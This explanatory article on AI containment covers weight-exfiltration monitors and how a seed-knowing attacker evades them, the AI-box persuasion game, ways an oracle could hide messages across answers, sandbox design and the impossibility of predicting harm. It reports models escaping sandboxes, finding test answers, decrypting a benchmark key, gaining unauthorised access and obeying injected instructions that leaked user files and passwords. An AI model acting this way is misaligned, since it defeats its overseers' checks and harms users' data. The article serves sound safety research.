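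They wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They put each version to 28 commercial language models up to 100 times, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timings alone, and tested them on versions the classifiers had not seen.

McDonald and Bar Or projected the results to a setting where only about one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, an eavesdropper could identify between 5% and 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. For eight of the models, the eavesdropper could find half of them. This setting is very different from the collected data, where nearly half the questions were about money laundering, and McDonald and Bar Or advise caution in interpreting the projection.

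They also tested three defences: adding random padding to each piece, sending several words at once, and inserting fake pieces. The defences worked less well on versions of GPT-4o mini than on most models, and each lowered the best classifiers' score there by only 3.5 to 4.8 points, from about 98 out of 100. Sending words in groups of five or more worked much better on most of the other models. Inserting fake pieces typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after the researchers told them about the problem.

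Studies of weight theft deal with a different channel, the model's answers, which a service has to send to its customers. Rinberg and colleagues examine a scenario in which an attacker controls the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking responses. This works because a language model usually has several plausible choices for the next token (a word or part of a word). The software normally picks one at random, but a compromised server can instead choose tokens that encode the hidden data.

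The defence relies on this randomness being repeatable. The software generates it from a starting number called a seed, so a trusted second server can rerun a sample of the responses with the same seed and check whether it gets the same tokens. Because of rounding differences between runs, even an uncompromised server's tokens do not always match exactly, and an attacker can hide data among those mismatches.

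Rinberg and colleagues prove a limit on how much hidden information a response can carry. If only *N* different responses to a prompt would pass the check, a response can carry at most log₂ *N* hidden bits, just as a bill with eight possible values carries at most three. In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model, the check left less than 0.5% of the original capacity. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate is under 1% according to the paper's abstract and 0.01% according to its introduction. They also assume that the attacker has no side channels.

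A patient attacker might stay within the normal rate of mismatches in every single response. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine the evidence across responses. In simplified form, their monitor starts with a score of 1 and after each response multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it does not, *q* is an upper estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ is a weight fixed before the response arrives. With an honest server the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. After an equal allowance for error in estimating *q*, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided that traffic and equipment stay similar to those used for the estimate.

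The monitor was tested on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 responses for each setting. When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor detected every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed could hide data only in places where an honest server might also have made an error. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor never detected this attacker, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token.

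At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take some 260 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,400, or roughly 30 responses of the length used in the tests. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that such rates could slow the theft of weights enough but do not protect small secrets.

Both defences are a form of Lampson's masking, since the owner of a model can work out what its answers should be by running a trusted copy. This exposes a server that tampers with the model's answers, but it would miss a message that the model itself wrote, because the trusted copy would write the same thing. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude one such case, in which a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour.

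None of the three studies tests whether anyone can contain a model's own messages. Limiting channel capacity is unlikely to help much, because messages can be short. A 100-character message takes about 800 bits in an ordinary text encoding, which takes 8 seconds to send at the Orange Book's highest threshold of 100 bits per second. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 also had an unsanctioned message board.

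## Containment as keeping an AI from influencing people

A message that stays within every limit on a channel can still do harm if the person who reads it acts on it. Philosophers who write about boxing mostly worry about this. David Chalmers presented an influential version of the problem in a 2009 talk and a 2010 article about the singularity, by which he meant a rapid rise in machine intelligence as each generation of systems designs a more capable one.

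Chalmers proposed that developers create the first human-level AIs in virtual worlds simulated on a computer. An AI could act freely in its own world but not directly on ours, while people watched it and decided whether to let it out. He called the ideal version, from which nothing leaks, the "leakproof singularity". *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of his talk, lists his rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (ways out of the simulation, a term from the film *The Matrix*), give it no external input, and go slow.

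In the article, Chalmers argued that the ideal is out of reach:

1. An AI is of use or interest to people only if it affects them somehow. At a minimum, they must be able to observe it.
2. Observing a virtual world lets information out of it, and that information affects the observer. A truly leakproof system is therefore "impossible, or at least pointless".
3. The people who built the world will presumably have some way to give the AI more access to ours, such as an internet connection. Whether it gets out is up to them.
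4. An AI that knows about these people and can talk to them may persuade them, for example by describing the diseases it could cure. A superintelligence could work out from human psychology which messages would succeed.
5. It may not even need to talk. An AI that had read human texts could predict how its observers would react and behave in whatever way would make them release it.
6. Developers therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well. They can't do this completely, because they designed the virtual world and its features contain clues about them.
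7. Even without clues, a superintelligence could plan for the possibility that its world has designers. If it wants to escape, it almost certainly will.

### What the argument proves

The first two steps are true of almost any instrument. A thermometer, for example, is pointless if nobody may read it. These two steps don't show whether a small amount of output could be both useful and safe.

In Chalmers's argument, the danger comes from the AI itself getting out, which is a further step from information leaving the machine. Whether the AI can take that step depends on how persuasive it is and how much it knows about its observers, factual questions whose answers will differ between a modest system and a superintelligence. Chalmers considered it hopeless to restrict a superintelligence to a virtual world but saw better prospects for earlier systems, and he concluded that developers should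 certainly build AI in virtual worlds. They could slow the simulation down while they studied it, leave a system with bad properties in isolation, and gradually lower the barriers for one that seemed benign.

Some of this was lost when others cited Chalmers. *On Controllability of AI* quotes an earlier paper that uses his remark about leakproof systems as an example of a consensus that confinement is impossible to maintain. But the remark is only about zero leakage. A box that leaks a little might still hold a human-level AI for years, and Chalmers recommended trying confinement.

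In one of 26 symposium commentaries on the article, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stressed that human intelligence depends on having a body. He also suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion, because values need a rich environment to develop in. If he is right, a bare virtual world might never produce a superintelligence that needed containing. Chalmers replied to the commentators in *The Singularity* (2012) that developers can simulate the physical and cultural surroundings as well. This may be a good answer to Heylighen, but it makes containment harder, because a simulated culture rich enough to give an AI human-like values would probably also teach it a good deal about human psychology, which developers of a leakproof world are supposed to keep from it.

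### The AI-box role-play

Chalmers's article refers readers to role-plays in which one person, playing an AI, tried to talk another into releasing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, devised the game in 2002 for people who were sure they could always refuse to release an AI. He played the AI, the other player was the gatekeeper, and they talked by text for at least two hours. A gatekeeper who kept refusing would win $10 in the first game, in March, and $20 in the second, in July. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five attempts.

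After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down fuller rules. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can resist by any means, including flat refusal. Neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy because he thought people who knew what had persuaded the gatekeeper would tell themselves it would not have worked on them.

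The games show that a human, using only text, could talk some people into letting an AI out. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded, so at least some of them misjudged how persuadable they were.

These results don't establish how often a real AI would succeed. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases in five would be consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Because the arguments were kept secret, nobody else can judge whether they would work on someone in charge of a real machine. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

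Other people have since played the game, with mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is an account of one gatekeeper's defeat. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI's player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. One reader commented that a gatekeeper could decide beforehand to refuse every offer in the same way and would then just be bored for two hours. According to another comment, a sensible person dealing with a real AI would say that the idea sounded plausible, then sleep on it and ask other smart people.

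Under Yudkowsky's rules for the AI-box experiment, the gatekeeper gains nothing by asking for a week to think, because the AI's player can declare that the week has passed. The gatekeeper also may not consult real friends or make the AI convince a committee. Other rules favour the gatekeeper. For example, the AI's player does not win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a device that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The game therefore leaves out cases in which someone lets an AI out without realising it.

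The gatekeeper has both the right and the physical ability to release the AI. Yudkowsky deliberately set aside the case of an AI that persuades a night janitor with a cellphone. When a gatekeeper gives in, no software has failed and nobody has exceeded their authority, so the AI has not escaped in Yampolskiy's sense. Most people who write about boxing would still call this a clear failure, because they treat the gatekeeper's judgement as part of the boundary. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* likewise lists human oversight among the weaknesses of confinement.

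### Letting the AI say less

If people are the weak part of the boundary, one remedy is to limit what the AI can say to them. Chalmers came close to this idea in his reply to the philosopher Jesse Prinz. He said that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody observes, and imagined superintelligent beings who leave millions of simulations running overnight and collect only statistics at the end. The statistics still leak some information, but much less than a conversation would.

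An AI that only answers questions is called an oracle. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to a 2011 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, accepts much of Chalmers's pessimism. An oracle could promise a world without poverty or disease, or design a useful technology with a hidden flaw. It might also become so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off, which would give it great power without leaving the box or asking to.

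The paper defends boxing anyway. It argues that a well-designed physical box would close every way out except social engineering (manipulating people). An oracle should also be easier to specify than an AI that acts on its own. Groups with very different values would want different things from an autonomous AI, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

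Yampolskiy proposed a protocol in response to Chalmers that restricts the questions and the answers. A "safe question" is one that people could eventually answer without the AI, with two possible answers that seem equally likely to be right. In his example, a scientist has two potential cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test, and asks the AI which to try first. Good advice brings the cure three years sooner, and bad advice is no worse than an unlucky guess. The AI's answer is a single bit. A group of experts can check beforehand that the question is safe, and only unintelligent programs that cannot release the AI communicate with it directly.

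A one-bit answer is too short to contain a persuasive speech, but an AI can send a longer message over several answers. Each yes-or-no answer doubles the number of possible sequences, so 20 answers can select one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 messages. If the AI may also answer "undetermined", the number rises to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. An AI that gives probabilities to three significant figures has at least 900 possible answers, so two such answers can carry almost as much information as 20 yes-or-no answers.

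As text, 20 bits are only two and a half characters in an ordinary encoding, so the scientist would need a codebook to read any hidden message in them. The greater risk is that people will act on the answers. Suppose they face 20 decisions, each between two options that look equally good, and exactly one of the 1,048,576 combinations would be disastrous. If they tossed a coin each time, they would have about a one in a million chance of choosing it. An AI that knew the disastrous combination could lead them to it every time. Yampolskiy's test for a safe question would not prevent this, because it applies to each question separately and all 20 would pass.

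People might not keep to the protocol either. Few important questions have exactly two equally likely answers that people could find for themselves. If the AI's advice kept turning out well, its users would have a good reason to relax the rules gradually.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested resetting the AI after every answer, so that it can't remember a plan from one question to the next. According to *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, such an AI might still smuggle out a dangerous message in principle, but it is unclear whether it could in practice. This depends largely on how well it can conceal that its answers are dishonest. The true answers to 20 questions will rarely spell out the message it wants to send, so on average it would have to answer about half wrongly.

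*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes catching an AI's false answers by asking it only questions that people could answer given enough time, then checking a random selection once the AI has committed to its answers. If 10 of 20 answers are wrong, checking five at random will expose at least one of them about 98% of the time. The paper adds that a thousand checked answers would give a good estimate of the AI's trustworthiness, however many questions people asked. That may be right for the typical answer, but the check offers little protection against a rare lie. If an AI lies once in 10,000 answers, a random check of 1,000 will miss the lie nine times out of ten.

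In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to practise with unreliable advisers. A chess player would receive advice from an AI that is far better at chess, without knowing whether the advice is meant to make them win or lose. Each recommended move carries only a few bits of information, but a player who follows a series of them could easily lose the game.

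In 2012, Chalmers thought Yampolskiy's analysis was excellent, but he was not sure he agreed that people should never release an AI, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. He expected that someone would inevitably build an unconfined AI of greater than human intelligence, and thought it better for the first one to be benign. In his view, the purpose of confining an AI could therefore be to release it eventually.

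### Bostrom's two kinds of control

Restricting an AI's answers is an example of what Bostrom calls capability control, which limits what an AI can do, whatever its motives. Boxing is one of his four capability control methods. He contrasts capability control with motivation selection, which shapes the AI's motives. Developers might give it explicit rules or goals, limit it to modest ambitions, or have it work out what people would want it to value. They could also start with a system whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent.

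*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* divides the methods a little differently, putting attempts to catch an AI misbehaving, such as leaving something tempting where the AI is forbidden to go, in a separate category called checks and balances. According to the paper, motivation has the most room for improvement, since people probably already have a good idea of how to lock a machine up. A complete solution to the motivation problem would be enough to make an oracle safe.

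Bostrom's two categories are harder to separate for an oracle than for most machines, because its developers would like one of its goals to be staying in its box. In a design called the counterfactual oracle, the AI gets a score for an answer only when a random process has decided that nobody will read it. Its developers then compare the hidden answer with what happened. The AI gets no score for answers that people read, so it has nothing to gain by manipulating the readers.

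The counterfactual oracle can still send answers to a reader, but its design removes the incentive to manipulate the reader. It is a method of containment if the term means keeping an AI from manipulating people, but not if it means limiting what the AI is able to do, because the AI could still write a manipulative answer.

### Turchin's layers

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collects more than 50 containment ideas and arranges them in four levels of defence, modelled on those of a nuclear power plant.

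| Level | Nuclear plant | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passive safety by design | A design that fails safely |
| 2 | Active monitoring of the chain reaction | Limits on the AI's abilities and on self-improvement, with circuit breakers that stop it if it turns against its owners |
| 3 | Barriers against escape | Isolation from the outside world |
| 4 | Remote measures to limit the damage | Ways to stop an AI that is already out |

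Turchin calls the whole scheme "multilevel AI boxing", but also uses "AI boxing" for the third level alone. Protection against social manipulation, the danger that Chalmers and Yudkowsky worried about most, belongs to the second level, so "AI boxing" in the narrow sense does not cover it.

The second level is meant to catch what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, when an AI that has seemed cooperative starts working against its owners. Turchin points out that an AI cannot hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so the decision might be visible, perhaps for only a millisecond. Detecting it requires an AI whose thoughts an observer can read, and Turchin acknowledges that most neural networks at the time were opaque.

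Turchin expects confinement to fail eventually and therefore recommends using the full AI as rarely as possible. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one is about 90%. That chance falls to 37% for 10,000 uses and to less than 1 in 20,000 for 100,000 uses.

This calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every use and does not depend on what happened before. That makes sense for a mechanical fault, but an AI waiting for an opportunity could behave perfectly for 999 uses and cause a disaster on the thousandth, so a clean record would be little evidence that the next use is safe.

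Multiple levels of containment are also less reliable if the same few people look after all of them. Turchin thinks that many independent measures together have a relatively high chance of containing a human-level AI, though perhaps not a superintelligence. If five barriers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all five will fail together only once in 100,000 times. With shared staff the failures are not independent, because an administrator whom the AI had won over could switch off the monitoring and then connect the machine to the internet.

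## Containment as a safe place to run tests

In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues define the containment problem as how to build a container in which researchers can test an AGI "safely and reliably". They start with a laboratory that has built an AGI but does not yet know its goals or abilities, whereas much of the writing about boxing starts with a machine that people already have reason to fear.

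The container has to stop the AGI from tampering with its surroundings without authorisation, so that the tests are safe, and keep what the testers observe accurate, so that the results are reliable. Definitions based only on leaks don't include the second requirement, so a program that leaked no information but gave its testers a false picture of how it works would still meet Lampson's standard.

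Protecting the observations still allows the AGI to lie in its answers, as long as a programmer who opens a debugger sees the computation that really took place. Babcock and colleagues expect an AGI that knows about a test to want to pass it, even when the test is for a property it lacks. An accurate record is therefore limited evidence, because the good behaviour it shows could stop when the test ends.

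### A game of Super Mario

The paper's main example is an AGI about as capable as a very clever person. Developers train it to play Super Mario, and its only objective is a high score.

1. The AGI explores the whole game, including its bugs, which to the AGI are as much a part of the world as electricity is to people.
2. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code from inside the game. With one of these, the AGI could set its score to the highest number that fits in the game's four-byte score field, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion.
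3. The software that connects the game to the AGI may copy the score into a larger field first. A much higher score is then possible, and the AGI looks for flaws that let it run code on the computer hosting the game.
4. It has now broken out of two restricted environments, and its score has risen enormously each time. It is running code on a server, where it might discover the internet and other games of Mario with low scores.

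The AGI in this story is not hostile and has no goal of escaping. Nobody on the project did anything obviously reckless, since they were only testing a game-playing program. They could not know whether it was able to find such flaws until they ran it. Babcock and colleagues conclude that the tests for whether testing is safe "are not necessarily safe themselves".

AI models have since done milder things of the same kind. In *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's stored history for the answers to a coding test, and identified the benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. Searching the history makes the test score worthless, but it need not send anything out of the machine, so it would not count as a failure under a definition based on leaks.

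### Six requirements

Ideally, developers could treat everything the AGI does as a series of pure, deterministic function calls. A pure function depends only on its inputs and changes nothing else, and a deterministic one gives the same result every time. Babcock and colleagues list six things a container has to do to keep an AGI close to this ideal:

- Prevent unintended channels. Besides the internet, these include radio interference and deleted files that remain in a disk's free space. Slides for a talk on the paper by Babcock and colleagues cite a 2015 attack in which a program accesses memory in a pattern that gives off radio signals, which a reprogrammed mobile phone can pick up.
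- Protect logs and debugging information, over which the AGI should have no direct control.
- Support reliable checks, including tripwires that shut the AGI down. The AGI should be unable to remove these or study them in detail.
- Make runs reproducible, so that developers can add instruments, repeat a run that went oddly and get the same behaviour. Any randomness has to come from a known seed.
- Allow a secure reset to a pristine state after each test. Wiping the disk may not be enough, because some malware reprograms the disk's own controller to add code to programs as the computer reads them.
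- Isolate tests from one another, even when they share hardware. METR reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes shared a message board in July 2026.

A container that blocked every unintended channel could still lack adequate logs, checks and reproducibility. Rounding differences, which also complicate the detection of stolen weights, make tests of current language models harder to reproduce.

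People who build tests for AI agents have made similar lists, though they usually call the container a sandbox. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents' security, runs each test in a temporary software container to keep tasks separate, make results reproducible and confine any damage. It can also record which files and network connections the agent affected, so testers don't have to rely on the agent's own account. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, includes a checklist for developers that calls for running the scoring code outside the agent's container and keeping the reference answers out of the container's file system.

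*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) makes the quality of the evidence part of its definition of a sandbox, which is a "bounded, instrumented" environment for testing. Anyone designing one has to consider attacks on the evidence as well as harm outside the sandbox. The paper also proposes that a claim about how a system will behave in use can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it depends on. For example, a complete record of the forces when a robot's gripper touches a load in a test may not show that the contact was safe if the gripper's calibration file is missing.

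### Why an air gap is not enough

An air gap mainly helps with the first of the six requirements, and the radio attack shows that it does not fully meet even that one. Cutting the Mario server's connection would protect other people's games but not the test itself. According to the slides, developers will use networked computers anyway so they "can get work done", and a likely compromise is to use routers that limit where messages can come from and go to.

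Babcock and colleagues recommend several different nested barriers, with alarms that go off when the AGI breaks through one. They had good reason not to trust a single product. For their 2017 guidelines, they looked up the major virtual machines and sandboxes in a public database of security flaws and found that researchers had discovered critical flaws in every one within the previous two years.

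Some attacks bypass the layers. A researcher might display the AGI's answer in a terminal window, and terminals treat certain character sequences hidden in text as instructions, for instance to change colours. The slides describe an old flaw in the terminal program xterm that let such text set the window's title to a command and then make the terminal enter that title as if the user had typed it. The AGI's text would then run as a command on the researcher's computer, even though the AGI had not broken out of its virtual machine.

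Anthropic came to a similar view of layered defence after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to check that configuration before every evaluation and to use a monitor that can end a run. It also asks them to let the model try to break out of the sandbox before the real test starts. This trial should happen under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, since it might not be safe either.

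### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock and colleagues thought earlier proposals for containing a superintelligence were too burdensome for a competitive project to use. They divided containment into three grades so developers could choose a level of protection suited to their work.

| Grade | Cost to developers | Examples | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | About the same as using a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, sandboxes | Groups that do not have an AGI yet but might build one without noticing |
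| Medium | Noticeable, but the project stays practical | Stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs; specialised hardware | Groups that know they may be close to human-level AGI |
| Heavy | Severe loss of speed or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers; running the AI entirely on encrypted data | Superintelligence |

The same concern can call for different measures at each grade of containment. For example, light containment would filter an AGI's training data to keep it from learning too much about people. Medium containment would run the AGI in a virtual environment with few clues about the outside world. Heavy containment would need a theoretical guarantee that even a full description of that environment revealed nothing significant about the outside world, which the guidelines say may be impossible to get in practice.

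In 2016 the grades measured only cost. The 2017 guidelines call containment "heavy" only if there are strong theoretical reasons to think an AI cannot get around it. Cost and strength often go together, but not always. The guidelines give a data centre in a very inaccessible place as one example of heavy containment. It would be expensive, but it is hard to see what theory would guarantee that it worked.

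A single scale also hides differences between kinds of protection. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute rates isolation separately for the tools a model can use, the computer it runs on and the network it can reach. A test of whether a model can attack websites might need a strong barrier around the computer but a fairly open network, which a single grade would not describe well.

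Babcock and colleagues believed that most researchers at the time needed only light containment and would probably accept nothing more. A weaker container might also be safer, because a researcher frustrated by a stricter one might break something essential to security to get on with the work.

### A container for the time being

The guidelines describe containment as "not a long-term solution", a point on which critics of boxing agree. It is meant to last only until developers have an AGI that shares human values and accepts correction. Developers are unlikely to get this right the first time, so they will need somewhere to test the versions that fall short.

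This is also why they care so much that the observations are true. If a box only held the AGI in, nobody would have a reason to open it. Developers need evidence that a system is safe before they can stop containing it, and they cannot use evidence that the system might have faked.

The plan has the same problem as Chalmers's simulated culture, since information about what people value would also help an AGI manipulate them. Some selection of data might be enough to teach values but not enough for manipulation. Even so, Babcock and colleagues expect that teaching an AGI human values, which is the work the container exists for, will weaken any defence based on keeping the AGI ignorant.

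### From tests to deployed agents

By 2026, "containment" also meant limits on agents that were already working for customers. In an account of its products, Anthropic describes two ways to limit an agent's "blast radius", meaning the damage it could do. One is to have a person supervise the agent's actions. The other, which Anthropic calls containment, is to restrict what the agent can do, for example with sandboxes and limits on network traffic.

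Anthropic came to rely more on containment because asking users for permission had worked badly. Users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of the agent's requests, and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent could write only to its own workspace and had no network access by default. This cut the number of requests by 84%. For Claude Cowork, an agent for office workers who may not be able to judge a computer command, Anthropic ran the agent's code in a virtual machine, which is a stronger barrier.

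*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) applies the word "containment" to groups of agents that carry out business processes together. Least privilege, an old rule of computer security, limits what a program can access. ElBendary adds "least agency", which limits what an agent may decide and specifies who must verify the decision. An agent that can read only job applications has very little privilege, but it could still have unlimited power to reject applicants.

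The paper's worked example is a system that screens résumés. Each step, such as assessing a candidate's experience, has a contract stating what must be true before and after it. Six constraints apply:

1. People approve the contracts before deployment, after a check for contradictions between them.
2. The system labels every action with the process it belongs to and the particular run, which covers one candidate for one job.
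3. The agent that carries out a step never verifies it. A separate verifier checks the agent's plan beforehand and the result afterwards.
4. Ordinary programs, not language models, check the structural rules, so instructions hidden in a résumé cannot persuade them to make an exception.
5. The agents lose their working memory at the end of the run, so one candidate's application cannot affect the next.
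6. An agent may keep a plan in its permanent memory only if the plan matches the log of what it did.

These rules govern the structure of the work, not its meaning. A misleading résumé might still lead an agent to record, in the right format, ten years of experience that the candidate does not have. ElBendary leaves such errors to separate safeguards. He argues for the constraints semi-formally, without the mathematical proofs that some other researchers on agent software aim for, and leaves testing on a working system for later.

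### What changed with the purpose

The clearest loss is the protection of logs, which Babcock and colleagues made part of the container's job. ElBendary instead assumes that tamper-resistant logs already exist, and several of the paper's arguments depend on that assumption. One such argument is that agents cannot secretly work together, because any dealings outside their contracts would show up as a mismatch between an agent's plan and the log. But if two agents communicate through an unlogged channel and neither mentions it in its plan, the plan and the log will match. A test container in the 2016 sense would have to block the channel itself.

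Anthropic found that containment can interfere with observation. Companies considering Claude Cowork asked why their security software could not monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that contained the agent also blocked that software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but says this is not the same as live monitoring. In a laboratory, the people who build the container also do the observing, so they can design it for both containment and observation, whereas a product has to work with its customers' security systems.

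Reproducibility and secure reset are also harder to keep. Nobody can exactly repeat a run that depended on live websites and a customer's changing files, although ElBendary's verifiers would let an auditor repeat the checks. Customers often want an agent to remember earlier work, but Anthropic warns that a malicious instruction saved in the agent's memory would take effect again every time the agent started.

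The new purpose brought in outside attackers and careless users, who hardly appear in the 2016 paper. In one case that a third party reported to Anthropic, a file in a user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the files were going to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to contact. Anthropic comments that the sandbox "worked perfectly", but the data still got out. Lampson would have recognised this as a leak through a legitimate channel. Anthropic responded by checking whose key a request carried as well as where it was going.

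Deployed agents may also need containment indefinitely. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send out the employee's passwords for a cloud service. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. A more suspicious model might have refused more often, but good values alone do not enable a model to detect that a plausible request from a trusted user is an attacker's work. Even an AI that met the conditions Babcock and colleagues set for doing without containment might still need limits on what it can access.

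## Containment as predicting harm: the impossibility theorem

If we could predict which programs would do harm, we could run all the others without a sandbox. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment in terms of this kind of prediction. A control strategy must stop the machine "when there is a reason to predict" harm to humans, and let it act otherwise. They proved that no algorithm can meet both conditions for every possible program.

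They also use the word in the more familiar sense of keeping a machine in a box. Their argument starts from a best case in which people can "perfectly contain" a superintelligence, so that experts can test it and decide whether to let it out. The theorem is about whether the experts have any general method for establishing that the machine is harmless.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. He worked with an abstract computer, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. It can carry out any algorithm that a real computer can.

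In modern form, the proof is short:

1. Suppose that a program Halt(P, I) always finishes and always reports correctly whether program P halts on input I.
2. Write a program G that takes the code of any program P and runs Halt(P, P), to find out whether P halts when its input is its own code. If the answer is yes, G goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, G stops.
3. Run G on its own code. If Halt(G, G) answers yes, G loops forever, and if it answers no, G stops. Halt is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

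Even very short programs can be hard to predict. For example, a program could test the even numbers in turn, starting at 4, and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, adds an instruction to do something forbidden if the search succeeds. The resulting program is safe if the conjecture is true and unsafe if it is false. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test of reasonable length even if the conjecture is false.

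### The proof

Alfonseca and colleagues divide containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if program R harms humans when it runs on input D, and FALSE otherwise. D can be as complicated as the state of the world. Control(R, D) computes Harm(R, D), then disables R if the answer is TRUE and otherwise lets it run.

They then define a program called HaltHarm(T, I), where T is a Turing machine and I is an input. It runs T on I and, if that ever finishes, calls HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time. The proof goes as follows:

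1. Suppose that Harm gives the correct answer, in a finite time, for every program and input.
2. It must then give the correct answer for the program HaltHarm with the input (T, I).
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people only if it gets as far as HarmHumans().
4. It gets that far exactly when T halts on I. So Harm returns TRUE exactly when T halts on I.
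5. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible. So Harm cannot exist. Control cannot exist either, since its decisions would reveal the same answers.

Step 3 assumes that a program can run without affecting anything outside, which is what people who work on boxing are trying to achieve.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine, that its possible inputs include every input a Turing machine could run on, and that its programming language contains at least one operation like HarmHumans(). They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

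This is the weakest step, because a machine that can run any program need not do harm when the program ends. An interpreter could run whatever program it receives but skip HarmHumans() wherever it occurs. It could still simulate every Turing machine, and its language would contain the harmful operation, but it would harm nobody on any input, and a reader could see this from its code. The ability to run any program is therefore not enough to make a machine's harmlessness unprovable, though a real superintelligence would hardly be this simple.

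The formal version is also stricter than the definition in words. The definition requires the strategy to step in when there is a reason to predict harm, whereas Control has to step in whenever harm will occur. If T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, there is little reason to predict that HaltHarm will ever hurt anyone. A strategy that let HaltHarm run would satisfy the definition in words, even if the search eventually found one.

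### Rice's theorem

The proof does not depend on anything specific to harm. If HarmHumans() printed a password instead, the same steps would show that no algorithm can identify every program that prints the password. The mathematician H. G. Rice published a general version in 1953. Rice's theorem says that a property of programs is undecidable if some programs have it, others lack it, and it depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input.

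The proof follows the pattern of HaltHarm. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and let Q be a program that has it. We then build a new program that runs T on I silently and then behaves exactly like Q. If T halts, the new program has the property. If T never halts, it never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that detects the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

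Almost any definition of containment based on what a program does therefore leads to an impossibility theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence, and conclude that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. For example, an algorithm can easily check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*). Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that the theorem does not strictly cover escape from a sandbox either, because an escape happens during a run and is not a feature of the function the program computes. The same kind of proof still works if at least one program escapes and if running another calculation first neither causes nor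 prevents an escape. A time limit breaks the second condition, since a long calculation could use up all the time.

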